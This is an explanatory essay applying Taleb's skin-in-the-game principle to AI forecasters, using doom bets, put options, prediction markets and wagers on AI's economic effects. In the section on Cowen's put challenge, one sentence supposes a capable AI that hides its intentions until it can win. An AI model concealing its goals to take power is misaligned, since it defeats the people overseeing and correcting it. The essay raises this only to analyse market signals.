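# Taleb's skin in the game principle applied to AI forecasters and leaders

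## What Taleb's principle says and why it is meant to work

Investors have "skin in the game" when their own money is in a venture. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and risk, uses the phrase for the rule that people who lose nothing when they are wrong should not make decisions for others, and that others should not rely on their forecasts. He set out the rule with the philosopher Constantine Sandis in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), and at length in the book *Skin in the Game* (2018). In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite it when they prefer bets and real-money markets to commentary, and when they ask what people who predict catastrophe, skeptics and the heads of AI companies stand to lose.

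Taleb uses "skin in the game" to mean symmetry, which requires anyone who takes the benefit of a risk to also carry part of its harm. The phrase is often used more loosely for any incentive, such as a bonus for good work, but a share of the gains alone does not meet Taleb's standard. His usual counterexample is Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary. In the 2019 Penguin paperback of *Skin in the Game*, Taleb writes that Rubin collected more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 crash, then paid nothing back and cited uncertainty as his excuse when taxpayers rescued the bank.

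Taleb and Sandis trace the idea to the code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was to die if his house collapsed and killed its owner. They call this the best risk-management rule ever because a builder knows more about the house than the client or the inspector does, and can easily hide cost-cutting in the foundation. Vengeance has little to do with their reasoning. The penalty need not match the injury in kind, and a payment is enough if it is large enough to hurt. They cite the Talmud's argument that "eye for eye" cannot be literal, since a blind man could then put out other people's eyes without losing any sight himself.

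The same rule applies to forecasters. Taleb and Sandis argue that predictions in social and economic affairs do not work, but that people take more risk once they have seen a number, and that whoever supplied the number rarely suffers for it. They conclude that a listener should ignore the forecaster's opinion and ask what the forecaster has done or committed to do. Taleb's version is "tell me what you have in your portfolio". In a passage of the book that Hopkins reprinted in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020), Taleb recalls saying on a television panel about Microsoft that he could not talk about the stock because he neither owned it nor stood to gain from its fall.

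Taleb accepts the risk that people will talk up their own investments. He thinks conflicts of interest, and even market manipulation, do less damage than impunity for bad advice, because journalists with nothing at stake play safe by copying one another. He doesn't measure either harm, so this is a debatable judgment. He also doesn't trust everyone with a financial interest. In the first chapter of *Skin in the Game* (Barnes & Noble), he warns against advisers who profit from their advice while the listener bears the harm. An adviser's portfolio is a reason to listen only if it loses money when the listener does.

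### Deterrence and filtering

Exposure is supposed to work in two ways. It immediately deters people who know about a danger and would otherwise hide it, such as a builder who has skimped on the foundation or a banker who sells insurance against a rare disaster and books the premiums as profit. Over time, it also removes people who do not know what they are doing, as when bad drivers end up off the road or dead. Taleb and Sandis argue that an unskilled forecaster who had to back each forecast with money would eventually go bankrupt, whereas one who loses nothing by being wrong carries on and adds to the risk.

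Taleb puts more weight on removing people who fail than on deterring them. In Penguin's edition, he calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence". He doubts that individuals learn much from their mistakes. In his view, flying became safer partly because incompetent pilots died in crashes, and the system "learned" by losing them. In a talk at Google, *Skin in the Game*, he contrasts this with trades in which people are judged by their peers. A friend in the restaurant business had noticed that most restaurants given prizes by journalists and other restaurateurs had closed.

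Taleb sometimes also claims that exposure sharpens a person's understanding. In Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?* he describes a letter from a firefighter who found his ideas on tail risk (the risk of a rare outcome so large that it outweighs many ordinary ones) easy to follow, while academics and financial modelers did not. Taleb explains this by saying that a firefighter has to understand risk. One letter is weak evidence, and the claim fits poorly with his view that people barely learn from error.

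Whether skin in the game works by deterrence or by filtering matters when judging a forecaster. Deterrence doesn't stop people who sincerely believe a mistaken forecast, because they will be willing to bet heavily on it. Filtering takes many rounds, and the losses must fall on the person who erred without ruining everyone else, so it can't screen out a bad newcomer. A single bet on one forecast is therefore decent evidence that the forecaster believes it, but weak evidence that the forecaster is skilled.

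Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient", and note that overconfident executives with large holdings in their own companies may end up taking more risk. They don't expect all makers to use their own products; the maker of a cancer drug should take it only if he has cancer. They also count reputation as exposure when a mistake lowers future earnings, as visible malpractice does for a surgeon. They object when the gains far exceed the damage to reputation, or when the harm comes late enough for someone else to take the blame. A forecaster with no money at stake may therefore still have something to lose, though people who quote the portfolio line tend to forget this.

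### An agent who keeps the gains

The mathematical part of the paper shows why a client cannot rely on good results alone. An agent runs a risky business for a client over many periods. The agent takes a share of each gain, bears none of the losses, and loses the job at the first loss. Taleb and Sandis find that, over a long horizon, the agent's expected total pay is approximately

γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

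Here γ (gamma) is the agent's share of the gains, E⁺ is the average gain in a winning period, and F⁺ is the probability that a period is a winning one. The fraction F⁺/(1 − F⁺) is the average number of winning periods before the first loss. The formula does not include the size of the loss, so an agent can raise this sum by making losses rarer but far larger, even if the client then loses money on average.

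Suppose γ is 0.2 and the agent can choose between two strategies. Strategy A wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1. Strategy B wins 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per period, before the agent's pay | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Average number of wins before the first loss | 1.5 | 9 |
| Agent's expected pay, bearing no losses | 0.3 | 1.8 |
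| Agent's expected pay, bearing 20% of the final loss | +0.1 | −2.2 |

With no share in the losses, the agent earns six times as much from B, the strategy that ruins the client. If the agent must pay a fifth of the loss that ends the run, which is 0.2 under A and 4 under B, the agent prefers A. The agent then takes the same fifth of both gains and losses, so whatever is best for the business as a whole is also best for the agent. The two strategies are an illustration, and so is the loss-sharing step, which extends the model and does not come from Taleb and Sandis.

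Judging agents by their track records makes the problem worse. After ten periods, about 35% of the agents who chose B still have a perfect record, against 0.6% of those who chose A, so a client who hires only agents with perfect records will hire almost nobody who chose A. Success also attracts money, and Taleb and Sandis calculate the effect when the sum under management grows with each good period. Their figures fit a run of twenty periods, so without growth the multiplier for B's odds is 5.47 instead of the long-run 9, and the multiplier for A's odds is 1.5. At a growth rate of 0.3 per period, the multipliers become about 446 and 11. Growth therefore raises the reward for hiding the loss from less than four times the reward for A's odds to about forty times.

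This demonstrates that the incentive exists under assumptions that suit the argument (identical independent periods, and a client who never looks inside the strategy). It doesn't establish how many bankers or forecasters behave like the agent. On that question, the paper offers historical examples such as IndyMac, a lender whose risks kept growing until it failed in the subprime crisis.

### Why a bet is not the same as an exposure

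Taleb distinguishes a binary bet, which pays a fixed sum on yes or no, from exposure, which is what a person actually gains or loses and grows with the size of the event. Because of this distinction, his work does not suggest that forecasters should bet.

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), Taleb retells a story from his book *Fooled by Randomness* (2001). A trader tells a manager that the market will rise, and the manager is furious to find that the firm's positions will profit only if it falls. The forecast and the positions are compatible because a fall can be less likely than a rise but much larger. Suppose the market rises 1% with probability 0.7 and falls 10% with probability 0.3. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3%, so it makes sense to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely. A pundit who always says "up"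 will be right 70% of the time, but people who keep buying on that advice will lose money on average.

The gap widens where the distribution has fat tails, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Taleb compares the average size of events above a high threshold with the threshold itself. For a bell curve, this ratio shrinks toward 1 as the threshold rises, so the probability multiplied by the threshold is a fair guide to the expected harm. For fat tails, the ratio settles at α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. At α = 1.15, which produces the "eighty-twenty" pattern, the ratio is about 7.7. If wars followed that pattern, those that killed more than a million people would kill 7.7 million on average. A bet that a war will kill more than a million people would pay the same whether it killed 1.1 million or a hundred million.

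In an earlier paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) warned against confusing the two kinds of payoff. In the part that appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they observed that a few people saw a European war coming before 1914, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill about twenty million people.

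Taleb therefore has a low opinion of prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. He writes that they may suit gamblers but "cannot hedge economic exposures", because nobody knows in advance how large a "collapse" will be or how many contracts to buy. He compares them to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone "very ill", whatever the illness. He is equally critical of forecasting tournaments, which score people on the probabilities they give to yes-or-no questions. He argues that under some distributions, a good record on such questions is likely to be a *reverse* indicator of real performance.

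This puts him at odds with many who cite him in favor of bets. Their reading has some basis, since Taleb and Sandis describe a bargain in which a listener heeds a forecast if the forecaster loses by being wrong, and a wager fits that description. But Taleb and Sandis also want forecasters exposed to the thing they predict, and a fixed stake on yes or no doesn't do that. Taleb grants, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a yes-or-no belief is equivalent to the price of a yes-or-no bet, so a bet is a fair test of a probability. But it leaves out the size of what happens, which is most of what matters for tail risk. This objection doesn't apply when the outcome really is binary, and Taleb's own list of such cases includes elections and whether a single patient survives.

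### The quarrel with Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, Taleb's co-author in 2013, is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose research program identified "superforecasters", people with top records in scored tournaments. Their collaboration did not last, and in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue against single-number forecasts of such events. In the published version, they called the superforecasting program a masquerade.

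Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in 2022, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, that the program was never meant to measure tail risk. American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to get better probabilities on questions that would soon be resolved, and they picked questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions, the program's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, who included intelligence analysts with access to classified information trading in a prediction market. Tetlock and his colleagues add that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used the same scoring method, when the results embarrassed political experts.

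They consider the two programs complementary. Any alarm system trades missed disasters against false alarms, and better forecasters can catch the same share of disasters with fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real events raise a false alarm in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. How many false alarms to accept is a question of values, and Taleb's warnings bear on that question. Their sharpest point is that precaution also depends on judgments of probability. Society cannot prepare for every catastrophe that someone can describe, and anyone who dismisses the fear that a particle collider will destroy the world is relying on a probability, whether or not they state it. They acknowledge that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested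 superforecasters on tail risks.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) conclude that skill at estimating P, the probability that some quantity exceeds a threshold K, gives no information about G, the expected harm from all the cases beyond K. If harm equals the size of the event, G is K × P plus a second term, which adds up the probabilities of exceeding each larger threshold. With fat tails, the second term can dominate. If events beyond K become rarer but much worse, P can fall while G rises. They deny that the two approaches complement each other and read the 2013 paper as denying it too, whereas Tetlock reads that paper as saying the approaches are complementary.

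Taleb's side is right that P, the chance of passing the threshold, does not by itself determine G, the expected harm, but "no information" goes too far. In the standard fat-tailed case, with α above 1 and the shape of the tail unchanged, G is proportional to P, so if the chance of a pandemic beyond the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, the expected harm rises tenfold. Taleb and colleagues would answer that α is below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the expected harm infinite. But it would then be infinite whether the chance was 1% or 10%, so it could not be used to rank threats, and Tetlock's question about which ones to prepare for would still have no answer. Neither side has evidence that forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions also do well on extreme ones.

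### Does the speaker's stake matter at all?

A more basic objection to the whole principle is that a claim's truth does not depend on who makes it or what that person owns. A forecast of a 10% chance does not become more accurate when someone bets $1,000 on it, and a sound argument is still sound when it comes from a tenured professor.

Taleb's critics have applied his rule to Taleb himself. The Economist's review, *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018), discusses his attack on the politicians and commentators who backed the 2011 intervention in Libya. The reviewer points out that Taleb had no stake there either, since he had not run for office or had to carry out a policy, and that the people with real skin in the game were the citizens of Benghazi, who might have died had NATO stayed away. If a missing stake refuted an argument, it would refute the cases both for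 and against the intervention, leaving nothing to discuss. Silvester, in *A forthright polemic on life and business*, remarks on how cleanly Taleb divides the world into good risk-takers and bad everyone else, and this habit invites the objection.

The best reply is to concede that a stake does not show whether a claim is true. Taleb and Sandis call their rule a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and designed it for people who cannot inspect a house's foundation. A client who could inspect the house would not need to know what happens to the builder if it falls. The stake helps outsiders decide whom to listen to when they cannot check the claim itself.

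The 2023 exchange shows how easily people confuse the two uses. Tetlock and colleagues had challenged Taleb to publish the results of his tail-hedging strategies, which amounts to asking what he has in his portfolio. Taleb and colleagues called this unscientific because one fund's track record cannot support or refute a mathematical claim. They are right about that, and any reader with the training can check the derivation. But a few lines later they ask why the superforecasters, if they are so good, aren't rich, and why they depend on public and charitable money. The tournaments' sponsor scored the forecasts and archived the data for anyone to inspect, so that question adds little to what the scores already show. It would have more force against someone who offers neither a proof nor a scored record and asks to be trusted for knowledge that nobody else can examine.

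## People who expect catastrophe: end-of-the-world bets and the challenge to buy puts

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan, who took the optimistic side of such a bet, paid first. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky can spend the money before the bet is settled, and he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans survive to January 1, 2030.

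Under the full terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would lose even if a disaster had killed nine people in ten, or if AI had taken all power from people but left them alive. This makes it a binary bet in Taleb's sense.

Nobody else took up the offer for nine years. Then, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reported that he had paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal for him because he doubles his money in under four years. He adds that pessimists should like it better too, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

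### What accepting the bet shows

The bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Let p be the probability of doom before the deadline, r the yearly return above inflation that money could earn elsewhere, and T the number of years. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to (1 + r)^T. A dollar put into the bet brings back 2 with probability 1 − p. The two are equal when

p = 1 − 0.5 × (1 + r)^T

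The bet favors the pessimist above this probability and the optimist below it. The 2017 bet runs for almost exactly 13 years. The 5% threshold for the 2026 bet assumes a length of 3.6 years, and any other starting date in 2026 would move it by only a percentage point or two.

| Real return available elsewhere | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
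| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None: the pessimist gains even at zero | 30% |

At a 5% return, then, Yudkowsky could have reason to accept the bet whether he put the chance of doom at 7% or 99%. The bet is also very sensitive to interest rates. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 invested would double in 13 years. Accepting the 2026 bet would take far more pessimism, but its implied interest rate is about 21% a year above inflation. Someone who can borrow at 10% above inflation would owe about $352 on a $250 loan in 2030, compared with $500 under the bet. Extinction would cancel either debt. A person with access to ordinary credit could therefore have reason to refuse the second bet at any level of pessimism.

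Accepting an end-of-the-world bet is also ambiguous, because people take such bets for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world, a joke about Caplan's perfect record in public bets. Colburn had already taken the pessimist's side of a larger bet in 2024, in which a donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colburn promised €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said his main aim was to show he was serious, and that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular. He also expected his own investments to more than double by then if the world survived, so he would expect to come out ahead on the bet even if the chance of doom were zero.

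The optimist takes a risk too, because a sincere pessimist has little reason to set the repayment aside. A pessimist who does set it aside ties up twice what he received and gains nothing. The donor in the 2024 bet calculated that he needed to expect at least 60% of the money back for the bet to beat a global share fund, and he trusted Colburn's reputation for repayment. Such trust works between people who know each other's standing, and the need for it is a large part of why these bets remain rare and small.

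Caplan's broader accusation is that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks a sincere one obviously would. Whether this is fair depends on how likely the person thinks extinction is. Suppose someone would normally borrow at up to 5% above inflation. A 20% chance of extinction within 3.6 years raises that limit to about 12%, which is below what many credit cards charge. A 90% chance raises it to almost 100%. Caplan therefore has a point against people who say we are nearly certain to die by 2030 but ignore this when managing their money, and very little against someone who gives a 20% chance.

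### Cowen's challenge to buy puts

Tyler Cowen, another economist, has argued since at least 2024 that people who fear an AI catastrophe should bet against the stock market. He renewed the challenge in August 2026 in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are well out of the money and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. A put option pays its owner if a share or index falls below a set price, and otherwise expires worthless. A put is well out of the money when the set price is far below today's price, which makes the option cheap. Unlike someone who sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, the buyer of a put can lose only what the option cost.

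Suppose an index stands at 100 and a one-year put at 70 costs 0.5. If the index falls to 60, the owner collects 10, or 20 times the price. To expect to break even, the buyer must believe there is at least a 5% chance of such a crash each year. A 10% chance of an AI disaster over a decade is only about 1% a year, so it doesn't justify the purchase by itself. But markets also crash for ordinary reasons. If those account for 3% a year, AI has to account for only the other 2%, or about 18% over ten years. The buyer may also accept a higher price, since the put is partly insurance and the money would arrive when it was badly needed.

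Whether the trade makes sense depends on the order of events. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when the owner of a put could cash in well before everyone died. If a failing AI system shut down ports and banks for a month, shares would probably fall far enough for the put to pay off. Smaller warnings would not move shares enough. Cowen complains that pessimists dismiss $100 billion in added cybersecurity costs as too mundane, but a loss of that size is well under 1% of the value of US shares and would leave a deep out-of-the-money put worthless.

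The trade fails if AI makes the economy boom and then kills everyone suddenly. The puts expire worthless every year, and in the last year nobody collects. In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that a person who bought the puts out of savings and then died would not have lowered their consumption. That is true, but it shows only that the trade would do no harm, and a person who expects this scenario still has no reason to buy. His stronger reply is that it is absurd to see the danger coming while assuming that everyone else, including investors, will fail to notice as the evidence accumulates. He grants that the position does not strictly contradict itself, and it is coherent if someone expects a capable AI to hide its intentions until it can win, which they may infer from how such systems are trained. The evidence might then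 persuade many people without lowering share prices, because companies would be earning record profits from the same systems.

Shares may also crash for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI, as happened within three months of Cowen's challenge. *The Big Short, AI edition* (Blakeley, 2026) described investors in October buying protection against an AI bust. They worried that data centers would take longer to pay off, and that higher oil prices would raise interest rates for an industry that builds with borrowed money. By November 22, the Nasdaq 100 index was 20% below its high (Nixon, 2026, *The Age of Fragility*). A put set 30% below the peak would still have been out of the money, but such options gain value as the market falls toward the strike price. A pessimist who had taken Cowen's advice in August might therefore have sold at a profit that autumn without being right about the dangers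 of AI.

### The same beliefs favor owning AI shares

Cowen quotes an objection from the science writer Tom Chivers, who said his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, making a bet against shares a terrible idea. Chivers also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen replies that one can own both shares and puts. That answers the first half of the objection, since a few thousand dollars a year in puts would hardly reduce the gains from a boom. The second half still holds for anyone who expects AI to kill everyone without warning.

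Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes a similar case from experience. People worried about AI safety had given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which he did and made money, and to take a job at the AI company Anthropic for the stock, which would also have made him money. He breaks their view into two claims, that AI will transform the world and that this carries a real chance of extinction. He argues that the first outweighs the second in any investment decision, so in financial terms the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits that it is "a little embarrassing" for them to look so much like optimists.

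Cowen gives no credit for these gains. He argues that a person who owns shares can be wrong about everything and still earn a normal return, so only bets against the market "reveal your true soul". This is a fair point about a diversified fund, but it doesn't apply to the out-of-the-money calls on share indexes that Yglesias also heard advice to buy. A call, the opposite of a put, pays only if the index rises above a set price, and its owner loses the whole stake if the boom doesn't arrive. Buying calls is therefore as exacting a test of belief as Cowen's, but like owning Nvidia shares, it tests the belief that AI will be powerful, not that it will be dangerous.

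There is also a mathematical argument that fear of extinction should leave a person's choice of investments alone. It comes from a 2024 essay excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which models an investor choosing between a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock. The simpler textbook case with one risky stock shows why it works. The best share of savings to hold in the stock is

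(μ − r) / (η × σ²)

where μ is the stock's average return, r is the bond's return, σ measures how much the stock's return varies, and η is the investor's aversion to risk. If the stock beats the bond by 5 percentage points, σ is 20% and η is 2, the answer is 62.5%. The chance of extinction does not appear in the formula. Extinction makes future money less valuable whichever asset the money is in, so it is a reason to spend more and save less, and no reason to move from stocks to bonds. But the model assumes that average returns and their variability stay constant until the end. Cowen denies exactly this when he says that prices will fall first. The mathematics therefore can't settle the dispute, which is about whether a catastrophe would give investors any warning.

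Many pessimists say they cannot buy puts because they don't know when the disaster will come. Cowen replies that they can buy short-dated ones each year, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. If someone spends $10,000 a year on puts that pay 20 times their price in a crash, a single success returns $200,000. Even if the premiums would otherwise have earned 5% a year, the buyer can wait about 14 years before the total cost exceeds that sum. Anyone who expects a visible disaster within a decade could therefore come out ahead, as long as the crash is sharp. In a slow decline over several years, the index might never fall below the strike price of any one year's puts.

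Cowen is less persuasive about motives. He suggests that pessimists don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that things "really won't be that bad after all". But most people with strong opinions about the world never trade options on them. His reasoning would also imply that anyone who kept paying into a pension during the Cold War didn't really fear nuclear war.

### Betting on protective policies

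A pessimist could instead bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or a US-China agreement to limit advanced AI. The winner of such a bet would have a better chance of living to spend the money. Suppose Ana thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 40% chance without it, or 45% overall. If she buys a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, she has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of winning the dollar and surviving to use it. If she keeps a dollar in savings, she has a 45% chance of surviving to use it. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 20 cents (0.09/0.45) for a contract that most traders who shared her 10% estimate would value at 10 cents.

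This gives her a reason to trade, but it also makes the price unreliable as a forecast. If enough people like Ana bought, the market would show a 20% chance of a moratorium that nobody believed in. The bet also doesn't isolate her views about AI, since she could be right about the danger and wrong about Congress. It ties up money that she could give to the campaign for the moratorium, and gives whoever takes the other side a reason to oppose the moratorium. The example also assumes that money is worth more when survival is more likely, which may not be true. To someone who wants to spend it on preventing disaster, a dollar could matter more just after a good law has failed than after the law has passed and the danger is over.

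Bets on earlier, more ordinary events avoid some of this trouble. A pessimist can bet on how soon AI systems will reach a given ability, or on whether one will cause a certain amount of damage by a certain date. Winning these bets would show that the pessimist understood AI better than the other side did, but would not by itself show that AI will kill everyone.

### Careers, donations and pensions

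Career choices and donations are often better evidence of sincerity than a $100 bet. Leaving a well-paid job to work on preventing a disaster costs far more than Yudkowsky stands to lose to Caplan, and donors don't get their money back even if they turn out to be right. But this evidence is ambiguous too. A safety researcher at an AI company may have given up nothing, since safety staff, like other employees, receive the stock Yglesias was told to go and earn. Donating to a cause also raises the donor's standing among its supporters.

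Retirement saving gets the most attention, apparently because it can show that people aren't acting on their stated beliefs. The essay on the end-times portfolio lists stopping pension contributions as one way for pessimists to act on theirs, along with spending more now. How much they should cut depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Take a person who divides savings between two equal stretches of life, with no interest, and for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much when spending is twice as high. If the chance of dying before the second stretch is p, the best share to set aside for it is (1 − p)/(2 − p). This is 50% when p is zero, 44% when p is 20%, and 9% when p is 90%. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction should therefore save slightly less than the neighbors, a difference nobody would notice, but someone who gives a 90% chance and still saves normally should be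 able to explain why.

Even then, insincerity is only one possible explanation. People also save normally out of habit, because of family, or to look respectable, and those with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. A campaigner who cashed in a pension to prove a point might also persuade fewer people, because many would take it as a sign of poor judgment. How people save and spend can reveal a large gap between the probability they state and the way they live. But it is too coarse a measure to distinguish someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% from someone who puts it at 30%, and most of the argument about AI policy is between people in that range.

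### Taleb's own position

In his many public statements about AI shares, Taleb discusses prices and says little about extinction. After Nvidia lost 17% in a day in January 2025, he told Bloomberg that future falls could be two or three times as large (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, he called the rally fragile, said that markets were underpricing tail risk, and advised investors always to hold hedges, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. By October, he was saying that tail risk in the stock market was higher than ever and recommending hedges over forecasts, according to *黑天鹅之父”塔勒布：股市尾部风险空前，建议投资者对冲而非预测* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

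His advice resembles Cowen's, but the reasoning is different. Taleb recommends protection to people who own shares, as a hedge against the money they would lose in a crash. Cowen wants pessimists to buy puts partly to prove they mean what they say. In an October 2026 television interview summarized in InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), Taleb also warned that investors who bet on a fall because of some particular event tend to lose, since markets can keep rising despite obvious dangers. He was equally critical of "naive" buyers of AI shares, because the pioneers of a new technology rarely end up with the profits.

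He also has a commercial interest in the advice. Taleb is a scientific adviser to Universa Investments, a fund that specializes in protecting clients against crashes, and he gave the February warning at a Universa event in Miami, as Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* noted. Universa's founder, Mark Spitznagel, gave a similar warning in September 2026, saying that the AI boom might last a while longer but that a huge crash was coming, according to 东方财富网's *知名黑天鹅基金创始人预言：AI繁荣还能撑会儿 但美股大崩盘很快到！* (2026).

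None of this breaks Taleb's rule by itself. The test is whether he loses when his listeners do. US shares were still setting records in October 2026, 21 months after his warning about Nvidia, and a client who had bought protection throughout would have kept paying premiums. A firm that sells protection can earn fees over the same period. If Taleb hedges his own savings the same way, he has been paying premiums too, and he passes the test. His advisory post alone doesn't show that he does, because it gives him a stake in the demand for hedges whether or not a crash comes.

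## Skeptics and pundits: wagers on AI's effects and real-money markets

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. DeBoer thinks the excitement about AI is a kind of mass delusion. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to transform the economy, and has long promoted prediction markets. DeBoer set 17 conditions, and he wins only if every one of them holds. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a site where people trade with play money, lists them all. These six show how wide they are:

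| Measure | DeBoer's limit | A change that would still count as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | No higher than 18% | A rise to 17% |
| Real GDP | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | Growth of 10% a year for three years |
| Labor productivity | Growth of no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three | Growth of 6% a year |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | A tripling |
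| Jobs in professional and business services | A fall of no more than 35% | The loss of one job in three |
| Jobs in any single occupational category | A fall of less than 50% | A fall of 49% |

DeBoer could therefore win in an economy that almost nobody would call normal, with output down about as far as in the Great Depression. He could also lose in a fairly ordinary one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into broad groups and, within them, hundreds of narrow occupations, and it is unclear from the offer which of these counts as a "category". If narrow occupations count, a halving of jobs for interpreters and translators would cost him $5,000.

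In late February, Manifold's traders put his chance of winning at 61%. A companion page, *Will the US economy still be normal*, prices each condition separately, and the one on occupational categories had the lowest price, at 71%. The two prices imply that this condition accounts for 29 of the 39 percentage points of doubt, and that the other 16 conditions add only 10. The split is rough because both prices move, but it suggests that traders were worried mostly about that loosely worded condition.

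The limits are wide because narrow ones would have turned the wager into a bet on recessions. The economist Arnold Kling discussed the offer in *AI and the Economy*. A commenter under his post, apparently deBoer, noted that unemployment reached 15% during the pandemic and said it was hard to set limits that an unrelated catastrophe would not break. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning but expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six to eight years, so deBoer could win the wager and be proved wrong about AI soon afterward.

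### Was Alexander's refusal a retreat?

Alexander declined the 2029 date and offered to take the same bet for 2036. In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the early 2030s and that it might need a few more years to affect the economy this much. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, an extravagant claim that shrinks to a modest one under pressure.

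The charge doesn't fit Alexander's published views. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and only a 25% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within three years of its arrival. So even if such an AI had appeared on the day of deBoer's offer, Alexander would have thought it unlikely to take over half of knowledge work by February 2029. The charge better fits people such as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who predicted in the same week that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A three-year bet on employment is a fair challenge to Suleyman's forecast, but deBoer offered the bet to Alexander, who had not made that forecast.

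The even odds were another problem, because Alexander should accept only if he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that at least one condition will fail. Someone who saw a 30% chance of economic upheaval by 2029 would hold an alarming view but still be right to refuse.

A larger wager from August 2026, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), handles this better. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, so someone who believes the chance is 25% and someone who believes it is 15% can both accept, even though both consider explosive growth unlikely. The stakes are also large enough that losing would hurt, whereas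 losing $5,000 may not hurt a successful writer. But the bet is binary, so Taleb's objection to fixed payoffs applies. MacAskill's side would lose even if growth of 14% a year from 2027 through 2033 made Americans two and a half times as rich.

Skeptics can make the same mistake. In Remmelt and Marcus's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as any two of three conditions: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data-center revenue at Nvidia. Both AI companies passed their thresholds so early that, as a commenter noted, even a solar storm that knocked out all electronics for the rest of the year would not have counted as a crash. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but this did not help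 Remmelt because the bet depended only on revenue.

### Bets that changed someone's mind

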